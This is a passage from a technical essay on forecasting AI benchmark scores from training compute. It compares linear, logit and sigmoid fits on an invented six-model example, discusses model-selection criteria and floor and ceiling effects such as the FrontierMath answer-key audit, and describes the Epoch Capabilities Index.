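Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this trade-off in *Spend Less, Fit Better*. They fitted scaling laws for eight kinds of training decision, such as the choice of learning rate or vocabulary size, and tested them on larger, more expensive runs. Their accuracy measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome. Fits to the cheapest half of the available runs averaged 0.32, fits to the most expensive half averaged 0.61, and fits to all the runs averaged 0.71. Including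 the cheap runs therefore helped on average, but the effect varied a lot between tasks. Dropping them improved predictions on four of the eight tasks, mostly by a little, and made them much worse on two. Li and colleagues explain that when the assumed formula is wrong, extra data from a region with a different trend can make extrapolation worse.

A forecaster who drops small models should set the cutoff by compute and choose it before looking at the forecast. A cutoff by score keeps the low-compute models that happened to score well and removes those that didn't, which raises the average at the low end and flattens the fitted line. The trend of 12 points per order of magnitude on GPQA Diamond uses a compute cutoff, since it applies only above 10^24 FLOP.

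### What happens when researchers repeat the whole fit

Nobody can retrain the industry's frontier models to see how much the fitted curve would change, but this is possible with very small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained thousands of language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They predicted loss, not benchmark scores, so their results apply to forecasts of frontier models' scores only by analogy.

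In an appendix they derive the same weights for a straight line fitted to the logarithm of loss. They call these weights leverage, although the term usually means a model's weight in the fit at its own position. For four equally spaced sizes and a target one step beyond the largest, the weights are −½, 0, ½ and 1. Any error in the largest model's result therefore passes into the forecast in full, while an error in the second-smallest has no effect. With K equally spaced models and a target one step out, the largest has a weight of 4/K, which falls to one half with eight models. The weights depend only on the models' positions, so they would be the same for a straight line fitted to benchmark scores.

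Lourie and colleagues also compared independent estimates of the whole scaling law. Each estimate used 128 training runs at each of four model sizes (4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters). The runs differed in their hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rate that a developer chooses before training. The estimated curves agreed well near the data but diverged far beyond it, mainly because they had different values for E, the irreducible part of the loss. At large enough scales, the forecast is little more than an estimate of E, and the losses at these four small sizes are too far above E to constrain it much.

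Extrapolation over a shorter distance worked well, but it needed a lot of tuning. Curves fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters predicted the loss at 268 million, eight times the size, with a typical error of less than 0.005 bits per character. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four hyperparameter settings per size, they saw no scaling law, and the fit became accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so careless tuning makes the small models look worse than they should. Because the small models have negative weight, this makes the forecast too optimistic.

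The same study shows how this can affect the choice between two ways of arranging a language model's layers, known as pre-norm and post-norm. Pre-norm did better over the sizes tested. When each design had its own estimate of E, the fitted curves crossed beyond those sizes, and post-norm was forecast to do better at large scale. When both shared one estimate, pre-norm was forecast to stay ahead. The data were not enough to check whether the two designs have the same E.

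### Choosing which models to train

A developer planning small training runs can reduce these problems before collecting any data. If scores scatter independently around the true line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the line's forecast is

σ × √(Σ wj²)

For the six models, the multiplier is 1.15, and the largest model accounts for half of the sum under the root. A prediction interval must be even wider.

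One remedy is to train the largest model several times and average the scores. Four runs of the model at 25.5 would lower the multiplier from 1.15 to 0.91, while four runs of the model at 24.0 would barely change it. Lourie and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed compute budget among model sizes when each run uses four times as much compute as a run one size down. In their four-size example, the largest size should get about a fifth fewer runs than the next one down but three times the compute. They have not yet tested this plan. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trains every model five times for a similar reason. It also cites a finding by Choshen and colleagues that several small models can sometimes give a better estimate than a single large one, because results vary with the random starting point of training.

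Wider spacing also lowers the multiplier. It would be 0.84 with three models at 23.0 and three at 25.5, and 0.75 with two at 23.0 and four at 25.5. The first of these designs takes about twice the compute of the original six models. Extending the range downwards, with six models spaced one unit apart from 20.5 to 25.5, would give a multiplier of 0.93 and take less compute than the original six. This works for loss, which falls smoothly even in tiny models, but on a hard benchmark the smallest models would score no better than chance.

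Models at only two compute levels cannot show whether the relation is curved, which matters especially when the forecast assumes a straight line. Lourie and colleagues used two well-separated sizes to fit each curve in their comparison of layer designs and kept a third, larger size to check it. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) found that two fits with the same number of observations can differ strongly in accuracy depending on which points they use. Li and colleagues automated the choice with a method that picks one run at a time, favouring those expected to most reduce the forecast error at the target relative to the compute they use. It reached an average R² of 0.79, better than fitting all the data, with 10% of the total training budget on most tasks.

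Compute alone doesn't fully describe a training run, because the same compute can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Many scaling studies fix the ratio of data to model size, often at around 20 tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that when size and data always rise together in this way, formulas that treat them separately can fit the results almost equally well with many different combinations of coefficients. Those combinations give different predictions for any model with a different ratio.

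Kricheli and colleagues tested this on models of 5 to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other was a grid of ten model sizes and twelve amounts of data. The narrow set fit its own training runs more closely, with an R² of 0.985 against 0.953, but the grid predicted held-out models better, with 0.932 against 0.837. The grid predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, but these came from repeated fits to the same training runs, so they are far from 1,500 independent experiments. As a cheaper design, they suggest splitting the runs evenly between two distant ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter.

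The advantage of using more varied training runs may not carry over to large models. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public collections of training runs, the more varied subsets did better only half the time, and the benefit has not been established for models with a billion or more parameters. These results also concern loss rather than benchmark scores. For a plot of benchmark scores against compute, they mainly suggest that a frontier model with an unusual ratio of data to size may not follow the curve of models trained with less compute.

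### Forecasters who cannot choose

Outside forecasters can't follow most of this advice because companies decide which frontier models to train, and they train each one for its commercial value. A forecaster can't order a second run of the largest model or a new model to fill a gap in the compute range.

The existing models are also close together in compute and far from the model being forecast, which makes the forecast sensitive to noise in their scores. Suppose the five GPQA Diamond models above 10^25 FLOP were evenly spaced on a log scale between 10^25.0 and 10^25.6, and a forecaster fitted a line to them alone to predict Grok 4's score at 10^26.7. The largest model's score would have a weight of 2.1 in the forecast, and the smallest's a weight of −1.7. Sampling noise of 3.2 points per score, roughly what a 198-question test gives, would be multiplied by 3.0, giving the forecast a standard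 error of 9.6 points. Adding smaller models makes the weights smaller in magnitude, but those models are older and less like the target.

Outsiders can still choose which existing models to include and which to check most carefully. The scores and compute figures that most need checking are those of the few models with the most weight in the fit. A forecaster can also publish how the forecast would change if the largest model had scored five points higher or lower. Rerunning the benchmark on that model would reduce the noise in its score, but it would not show what a second model with the same compute would have scored. Scores usually differ more between two such models than between repeated runs of one model.

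## Choosing between a line, a logit fit and a sigmoid

A forecaster with accurate scores and compute figures still has to choose which curve to fit to them. For the six invented models, this choice can change the forecast at 26.5 by almost 12 points. The largest model's score would have to change by about 14 points to change the linear forecast by that much.

### Four curves through the same six models

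Two of the four curves compared here are the linear fit and the logit fit. The other two are S-curves for a test with four options per question, on which guessing earns 25%. One has a ceiling of 100% and the other a ceiling of 80%, as might suit a test with many faulty questions. Once the forecaster has fixed the floor L and the ceiling U, an S-curve needs no computer search, because a straight line fits the rescaled log-odds:

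ln((S − L) / (U − S)) = a + b·x

The table gives the results after converting everything back into percentages. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared residual.

| Curve | Typical miss on the six models (points) | Value at 25.5 (%) | Forecast at 26.5 (%) | Forecast at 27.5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear fit | 0.9 | 70.6 | 87.0 | 103.5 |
| Logit fit | 0.9 | 70.4 | 82.6 | 90.4 |
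| S-curve, floor 25, ceiling 100 | 2.0 | 73.6 | 89.3 | 96.4 |
| S-curve, floor 25, ceiling 80 | 1.2 | 70.8 | 77.6 | 79.5 |

All four curves pass within about one or two points of the typical score. The largest model scored 71%. At ten times that model's training compute, the curves forecast scores from 77.6% to 89.3%. At 100 times, the highest and lowest forecasts are 24 points apart.

The curves predict different gains from the next tenfold increase in compute. The linear fit adds 16.5 points for every tenfold increase. In the logit fit, ten times the compute doubles the odds of a correct answer. A score of 70.4% means odds of about 2.4 to 1, and doubling them gives 4.7 to 1, or 82.6%. The S-curves also multiply the odds by a constant, but they calculate the odds from the score's position between the floor and the ceiling. The multiplier is 3.3 for the higher ceiling and 4.5 for the lower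 one. The curve with the lower ceiling still gains only seven points, because its fitted value at 25.5 is just nine points below the ceiling.

An S-curve with a floor of 25% gives the highest forecast at 26.5, above the straight line's, even though the curve has a ceiling. The smallest model's score of 30% is only five points above guessing, so the curve has to climb steeply from there to reach the larger models' scores. It is still rising by about 20 points per order of magnitude where the data end.

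### Errors in points and errors in log-odds

Three of these fits minimise squared errors in log-odds, and only the linear fit minimises squared errors in points. The difference matters because a one-point change in a score moves the rescaled log-odds by

(U − L) / ((S − L)(U − S))

A one-point change in score moves the log-odds least halfway between floor and ceiling, and the effect grows without limit near either end. For the plain logit fit, the effect hardly varies across the six models, whose scores are all between 30% and 71%. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a one-point change moves the log-odds four times as much at 30% as at 62%, so an error of that size adds 16 times as much to the sum of squares. If the smallest model had scored 27% instead of 30%, the forecast from the logit fit with this floor would rise from 89.3% to 92.9%, while the linear forecast would rise only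 from 87.0% to 88.5%. A score at or below the floor has no log-odds, so the forecaster would have to drop that model or alter its score.

The alternative is to fit the same S-curves to the scores themselves, using a computer search to find the best a and b. The forecast then falls from 89.3% to 87.4% with a ceiling of 100%, and from 77.6% to 77.3% with a ceiling of 80%. The plain logit forecast barely changes, from 82.6% to 82.5%.

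Which scale is better depends on the source of the scatter. On a 198-question test, sampling noise gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points at a score of 50% and 1.5 at 95%. In log-odds, the standard error is 0.14 at 50% and 0.33 at 95%. An unweighted fit therefore gives extreme scores too much weight in log-odds and too little in percentage points. Logistic regression on the number of questions answered correctly gives each score the right weight for this kind of noise.

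Sampling explains only part of the scatter, because models with similar compute also differ in data and training methods. The natural scale for those differences is log-odds if better data and methods multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor anywhere on the curve, and the raw score if they add a fixed number of points. Six models are too few to show which is closer to the truth.

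### Why early data barely fix the ceiling

The forecaster could also leave the ceiling free and let the data choose it. This works badly when most of the data come from before the bend, for reasons visible in the formula for the sigmoid. Well below the midpoint m, the curve is approximately

S ≈ L + (U − L)·e^(k(x − m))

Doubling the height U − L and moving the midpoint to the right by ln(2)/k leaves this expression unchanged. Low scores therefore cannot distinguish a low ceiling nearby from a high one further away. Around the midpoint the curve is almost straight:

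S ≈ (L + U)/2 + k(U − L)/4 · (x − m)

Scores near the midpoint of a sigmoid determine its slope there, k(U − L)/4, but a tall curve with a small k can have the same slope as a short one with a large k. The ceiling U can be estimated only from the curve's departure from a straight line, which grows roughly with the cube of the distance from the midpoint. At a log compute of 25.5, the logit fit to the six models is 1.3 points below its tangent at the midpoint, which is less than the sampling noise in a single score. At 26.5, it is 6.3 points below.

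Assuming a floor of 25%, we can see how loosely the six scores constrain the ceiling by fitting the S-curve to them with the ceiling fixed at several different values.

| Assumed ceiling (%) | Typical miss (points) | Forecast at 26.5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 1.3 | 73.7 |
| 80 | 1.1 | 77.3 |
| 90 | 1.3 | 83.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 87.4 |

Curves with ceilings of 75% and 90% fit equally well, but their forecasts differ by more than nine points. The floor matters too. With a floor of zero, an impossible ceiling of 120% fits slightly better than one of 100% and gives a forecast of 86.7%.

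Fits to real models can also have impossible ceilings. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a broken power law, a formula that smoothly joins two power laws, to their results on twelve benchmarks. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the fitted curve levels off at 152%. Another parameter sets the break, the compute level at which one power law gives way to the other. On all twelve benchmarks, the fitted break is above the compute used for the largest model trained, and on eleven it is 7 to 26 times that compute. Because the transition is gradual, the parameter still affects the curve within the range of the data, but the location of the break is an extrapolation.

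In a separate test, Krajewski and colleagues added a ceiling to a simpler formula and estimated it from their smaller runs. The fitted ceiling was 100% for seven of the twelve benchmarks and a plausible 90% to 95% for another three. It was 78% for Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and 51% for WebQS, a set of factual questions. The researchers considered these last two values unlikely to be correct because the scores in the fit were still far from perfect.

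Although the fitted ceiling on WebQS was implausible, it reduced the average forecast error on the larger, held-out runs from 1.7 points to 0.3. A ceiling parameter can improve short-range forecasts by fitting a slight bend in the curve, even when its value is wrong, so good short-range forecasts are weak evidence that a fitted ceiling is real.

### A ceiling estimated from a long training run

Estimating a ceiling can work when the data extend well past the bend. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits this curve to a model's pass rate R during reinforcement learning:

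R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls the steepness. The curve is a sigmoid in log compute. The horizontal axis is GPU-hours within one training run, so each successive point shows the same model later in training.

The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and its pass rate leveled off near 65%. A sigmoid fitted to the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 64.5%, while a power law of the form A − D/C^B fitted to the same stretch gave 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% but left the sigmoid's at 64.5%. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to the late part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours.

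When compute C is far above C_mid, the sigmoid reduces to A − D/C^B, which makes it almost the same as the power law. The two fits give different ceilings because of the early points. The power law can't represent a slow start, so when the early data contain one, fitting them distorts its parameters.

The sigmoid fit had very favourable data, with about 75 measurements, each based on 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. The fitted midpoint was about 10,900 GPU-hours and the fitted steepness was 1.70, so the curve had completed 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and the data already covered most of the bend. Even so, when the researchers repeated a shorter run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way, and they recommend a margin of 2 points.

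A plot of frontier models has one point per model, and the models differ in training recipe as well as compute. In the six-model example, the curve with a ceiling of 80% has completed 83% of its climb at 25.5, while the curve with a ceiling of 100% has completed 65%. We cannot tell from the data which ceiling is right, so we also cannot tell how much of the bend the plot already includes.

### A parallel case with dates on the horizontal axis

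A dispute over another measure of AI progress also depends on the scale of the errors and the location of the bend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR plotted the horizon against release date, not compute, and reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

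Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's data for 15 frontier models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Only three of the 15 models came out after that date, the last in November 2025. A sigmoid of this kind levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so the fitted curve can at most double after that date.

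The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid because it measures errors in the horizon itself, which the sigmoid was fitted to minimise. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counted the same for an old model as for a new one. When errors are measured in the horizon itself, the newest models dominate the total because their horizons are long. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that fits with different error measures are not directly comparable.

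Ge and colleagues also built a model with separate sigmoids for base ability and for the contribution of reasoning training. The reasoning sigmoid reaches its inflection point in June 2026, a year later than the single curve does. They say that continued exponential growth is also plausible and that data alone cannot rule out either curve. They present their fits as evidence that such forecasts are fragile.

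### How the curves do on held-out models

Tests on held-out models can show whether a flexible curve earns its extra parameters. The simpler formula that Krajewski and colleagues used has only two:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. They rejected an ordinary power law for accuracy because it can only flatten as compute grows, while some of their benchmarks first steepened and then flattened. The two-parameter formula can do both. Fitted to the six invented models without adjusting for guessing, it forecasts 80.3% at 26.5, with a typical miss of 1.4 points.

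In the back-test where the two-parameter formula missed by about two points on average, the six-parameter broken power law missed by 2.5. Neither formula was reliably better, since each had the smaller error on six of the twelve benchmarks, and some of the differences were large. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two-parameter formula was off by 1.9 points and the broken power law by 5.6. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the two-parameter formula was off by 2.6 points and the broken power law by 0.4.

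In a summary that also included methods based on loss, the broken power law fitted the data more closely than the simple formula, with a typical in-sample error of 0.7 points against 1.1, but it forecast less accurately, with an average error of 2.0 points against 1.5. One would expect this if some of its extra parameters had fitted noise.

Two-parameter curves can also forecast badly, even when they fit the available data well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* fits a sigmoid to the accuracy of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, against the logarithm of training steps. It uses checkpoints up to step 80,000 to forecast accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as many steps. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, the sigmoid fitted the early checkpoints well but overshot the final accuracy by about 11 points.

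The sigmoid's error averaged 5.5 points across ten benchmarks, ranging from less than 0.1 on OpenBookQA, a science test, to 12.9 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The model, training data and type of curve were the same for all ten, so a curve's success on one benchmark is not a good reason to trust it on another.

### Tasks that may have no smooth curve

For some tasks, searching for the right curve may be pointless. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a 2025 paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho, which found that only about 39% of the tasks in an earlier collection scaled in a predictable, linear way. The same review cites work on machine translation by Isik and colleagues, in which translation quality got worse while the training loss kept falling. Any curve that only rises with compute would miss such a reversal.

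Krajewski and colleagues dispute the claim of unreliability, citing smooth trends on all twelve of their benchmarks. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since following a straight line is a stricter requirement than following some smooth curve. The conditions also differ, because Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, held the ratio of data to model size constant, and left out runs that scored within five points of random guessing when they fitted the simple formula.

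The researchers also report that the fits are fragile below a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Scores can rise in steps or even fall on benchmarks that combine different kinds of task or award credit only above some threshold. The training data also matter. A second series of models, trained only on general web text, stayed at the level of guessing in mathematics and programming, although their scores on eight other benchmarks still followed the formula.

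The trends can therefore be smooth within one recipe but irregular across developers, who each use a different recipe. A forecaster with one frontier model at each compute level cannot easily tell a jagged trend from a smooth one with scatter around it.

### What selection criteria can settle with six points

Statisticians have standard tools for choosing between curves. The best known is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which for a least-squares fit is

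AIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + 2k

Here n is the number of models, SSR is the sum of squared residuals, and k is the number of quantities estimated from the data, including the size of the noise. A lower value is better, and the term 2k penalises extra parameters. Analysts usually consider a difference of less than 2 too small to choose between curves.

These figures use fits to the scores for all four curves, because a fair comparison requires minimising errors on the same scale. Each curve has two fitted coefficients, so AIC penalises them equally. The logit fit has the lowest AIC. The linear fit has an AIC 0.4 higher, the S-curve with a ceiling of 80% has one 2.3 higher, and the S-curve with a ceiling of 100% has one 7.1 higher. These differences are strong evidence against the curve with the 100% ceiling but barely separate the other three, whose forecasts are 82.5% (logit), 87.0% (linear) and 77.3%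 (80% ceiling).

Even the evidence against the last curve is weak. AIC estimates the noise from the residuals, which are small here because the six scores happen to lie very close to a line. If the scores came from a 198-question test with a standard error of 3.2 points, the forecaster could use that standard error instead and replace AIC's first term with SSR/3.2². The gap between the best and the worst curve would then shrink from 7.1 to 1.1, which is too small to rule out any of the four.

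The criterion is no more helpful for deciding whether to estimate the ceiling. Adding one parameter pays off under plain AIC if it reduces the SSR by 28%, which an overfitted curve can easily manage with six points. Because plain AIC is too lenient in small samples, statisticians add a correction of

2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

With six models, an extra parameter has to reduce the sum of squared residuals (SSR) by more than 99% to improve the AICc, the version of the Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrected for small samples. With nine models, the threshold drops to 55%. For a four-parameter sigmoid fitted to six models, k is 5, so the correction's denominator is zero and the AICc is undefined. The choice of curve therefore depends mainly on whether the forecaster uses AIC or AICc. The Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, replaces AIC's 2k penalty with k·ln(n). It is usually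 stricter than plain AIC, but its penalty is smaller when there are fewer than eight points.

Cross-validation tests each curve on models left out of the fit, so it needs no penalty formula. Leaving out one of the six models at a time gives a typical error of 1.2 points for both the linear and logit fits, 1.7 for the S-curve with an 80% ceiling and 3.3 for the S-curve with a 100% ceiling. However, four of the six tests are interpolations, and the other two extrapolate only half a unit beyond the remaining data.

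A better test for this purpose covers the same distance as the forecast. The forecaster fits each curve to the four smallest models, the largest of which is at 24.5, and forecasts the score of the model at 25.5, which was 71%. The linear fit gives 70.1%, the logit fit 69.9%, the S-curve with a ceiling of 80% gives 72.3%, and the S-curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 81.2%. Three of the four curves have errors below 1.5 points, yet their forecasts for the next order of magnitude differ by more than nine points.

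The fourth curve's failure depends on a single score. If the smallest model had scored 33% instead of 30%, a difference within the noise of a 198-question test, all four curves would have missed the model at 25.5 by two to four points. The comparison would then have given no reason to reject any of them.

Developers with many training runs can do better by repeating the holdout test at different extrapolation distances. Krajewski and colleagues moved the cutoff between fitted and held-out runs across a wide range of compute and counted how often the relative error stayed below 10%. The two-parameter formula was the most robust under this test, although the broken power law did better in some cases. With six models, a developer can try only one or two cutoffs.

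Parsimony, the preference for the simplest adequate curve, is a reason to avoid the four-parameter sigmoid and the broken power law. It does not help in choosing among the four fits in the first table, which all estimate two coefficients. Fixing the ceiling at 80% instead of 100% adds no parameters to estimate, but it lowers the forecast by almost 12 points. The straight line has the simplest formula, but it is the only one of the four that predicts an impossible score at 27.5.

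Information from outside the plot can narrow the choice more than any of these criteria. The number of answer options gives a good estimate of the floor, and an audit of the questions can limit the ceiling. It is better to fix both before fitting than to estimate them from six scores. A seventh model would help only if it used far more training compute than the other six. At 26.0 the linear fit predicts 78.8% and the logit fit 77.0%, a difference that noise in one score could easily hide. Until larger models are available, a forecaster can report the result from each curve that remains plausible, or average the results.

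## Scores near the floor and the ceiling

Large differences in ability produce small differences in score near a benchmark's floor or ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. GPT-2 is much more capable than GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 is better than o1, but both would probably get nearly everything right on Winogrande, the pronoun test. On a plot, however, such scores look as informative as any others.

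### Guessing and format failures

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions on a multiple-choice test and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Its expected score is

S = k + (1 − k)·g

A model that can answer 5% of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest should score 28.75%, against 25% for one that picks at random on all of them. On a 198-question test, the standard error near the guessing level is 3.1 points, so noise easily hides this 3.75-point gap. The test would need about 530 questions for the gap to equal two standard errors.

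Forecasters often solve the formula for k and fit their curve to the result:

k = (S − g) / (1 − g)

Correcting scores for guessing puts tests with different numbers of options on the same scale. It recovers none of the lost information, because with four options it increases the noise by a third along with the differences between scores. It also assumes that each of a model's answers is either reliably correct or a random pick from all the options. A model that could rule out two of the four options on every question would score 50%, and the formula would convert this to 33%, as if the model had answered a third of the questions reliably and guessed the rest.

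Mistral 7B scored 14% on GPQA Diamond, which is 3.6 standard errors below chance and too low to be plausibly explained by bad luck. The formula turns this score into −15%, which has no log-odds, so the problem is easy to see. Errors are harder to notice when the score stays above chance. If a model knows 40% of the answers but puts a fifth of its replies in the wrong format, it scores 44% instead of 55%, and the formula gives a believable 25% for k. The forecaster can catch this only by checking how many replies the marking program failed to read.

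### Faulty questions and the FrontierMath audit

If a fraction e of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − e. FrontierMath shows that e can be large and hard to estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June after a human review, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. A forecaster would have set the ceiling at about 67% in May and about 58% in June. For a model that scored 55% on the original test, the first ceiling implies that it solved 82% of the sound problems, and the second implies 95%.

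The changelog lists changes by difficulty. In Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 295. In the research-level Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven, leaving 43. The original error rates were therefore 43% of 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives 43% and 40%. The Tier 4 figures may differ because two of its problems are public and don't count towards reported scores, and 19 errors among the other 48 would be 40%.

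For models with only an original score, Epoch AI rescales it so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. In Tiers 1–3 it divides by 0.57, so 40% becomes 70%, and a trend of 10 points per order of magnitude becomes 17.5. The rescaling assumes that models always fail the faulty problems and that the sound problems are, on average, as difficult as the faulty ones. The second assumption could easily be wrong, since hard problems give their writers more opportunities for mistakes.

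Suppose a model solves 80% of the sound problems in Tiers 1–3 but would solve only 60% of the faulty ones after correction. Its original score is 46%, which rescales to about 80%, but its score on the corrected test is 72%. For models tested on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the corrected score in its capability index. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Comparisons between models should therefore still be useful, but a forecaster can't plot scores from both versions together without rescaling.

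### Fits through saturated scores

Suppose the test in the six-model example has a ceiling of 80%, and three larger models, at 26.0, 26.5 and 27.0 on the log compute axis, score 75%, 78% and 79%. These numbers, also invented, lie quite close to an S-curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 80%. The table compares fits to all nine models.

| Curve | Value at 25.5 (observed 71%) | Value at 27.0 (observed 79%) | Forecast at 27.5 (%) |
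| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear fit | 65.7 | 85.4 | 91.9 |
| Logit fit | 66.8 | 82.7 | 86.5 |
| S-curve, floor 25, ceiling 80 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

The saturated scores lower the line's slope from 16.5 to 13.1 points per order of magnitude. The line is now too flat in the middle, where it is five points below the model at 25.5, and still too steep at the top, where it soon forecasts scores that are impossible on the test. The plain logit fit has a milder version of the same problem because its ceiling is 100%.

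Noise is still a problem when the ceiling is right, because the third fit still minimises errors in rescaled log-odds. If the largest model had scored 79.8% instead of 79%, that curve's value at 25.5 would rise by two points.

The same thing happens near 100% on an ordinary logit scale. For a test of n questions, the standard error of a score's log-odds is approximately

1 / √(n·p(1 − p))

On a benchmark of 198 questions, the standard error of the log-odds from sampling is 0.16 at a score of 71% and 0.71 at 99%. One more correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.025 at 71% and by 0.70 at 99%. If sampling were the only source of noise, the 99% score should get about a twentieth of the weight of the 71% score.

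### Remedies and their costs

Logistic regression gets these weights right because it uses a binomial likelihood. For a model with r correct answers out of n, the fit adds up

r·ln(p) + (n − r)·ln(1 − p)

where p is the curve's value for that model, and the computer looks for the curve with the highest total. A perfect score causes no difficulty, because its contribution is just n·ln(p). This matters on small tests, where the usual standard error for 198 correct answers out of 198 is zero. A model with a true accuracy of 98.5% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues more generally that the usual error bars are often far too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

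The binomial method assumes that all scatter comes from the sampling of questions. On a 1,000-question test, this implies that a model near 71% will land within about three points of the curve 95% of the time. Real models with nearly the same compute differ by much more, so the method's prediction intervals are too narrow. A beta likelihood handles this better because it has a noise parameter that the forecaster can estimate from the data. The beta distribution also describes a quantity between 0 and 1 and becomes narrower near both ends. But it can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, so the forecaster has to move them inwards by an arbitrary amount.

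Some forecasters drop saturated models, which biases the fit if they select them by score. Suppose models at one level of compute have an average score of 88% with a standard deviation of four points. If the forecaster drops every score above 90%, the remaining models average 86%. At a higher level of compute, where the average is 90%, the remaining models average 86.8%. A true gain of two points now appears as less than one, because the rule removes the models that did unusually well. A cutoff by compute avoids this bias, as it does for small models near the floor. But it also discards the models nearest to the target, and in the nine-model example it would again produce the line that forecasts 103.5% at 27.5.

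Fixing the ceiling at a value from an audit means it doesn't have to be estimated from the scores, but any mistakes in the audit carry over into the forecast. For FrontierMath, it would have made sense to try several ceilings between 55% and 70%.

A harder test is the only remedy that gives new information about the best models. But older models mostly score near zero on it, and testers rarely run old models on new tests, so there is no trend to extend. This lack of a trend is the main reason for joining tests into a single scale.

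### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues built such a scale by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks together, from 1,324 scores. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The method resembles item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who sat different exams. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2025 can be compared on one scale even if they share no benchmark.

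The formula has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the method to current data, fixes the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

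Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. Under the formula, a model with an ECI of 174 should score 99.7% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML. Ten more ECI points would add about 0.2 percentage points on ARC-AGI and five on WeirdML, so the gain would be detectable only on WeirdML.

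*A benchmark is a sensor* quantifies the loss of precision near the ceiling. In a simplified version of the index, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% corresponds to 176 ± 4. The calculation divides a constant noise level by the slope of the curve, which is about five times smaller at 95% than at 50%. If the noise shrinks towards the ceiling, as it does in binomial sampling, the uncertainty grows only 2.3-fold, to about 1.7 points.

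The index treats capability as a single number, which works fairly well for language models. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions matched real scores with an average R² of 0.81. Some errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Humans fit the scale much less well. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most people do nearly perfectly on abstract reasoning tests and barely beat chance on GPQA-type questions, while many models show the reverse. Its version of the index therefore gives every model and human group four abilities.

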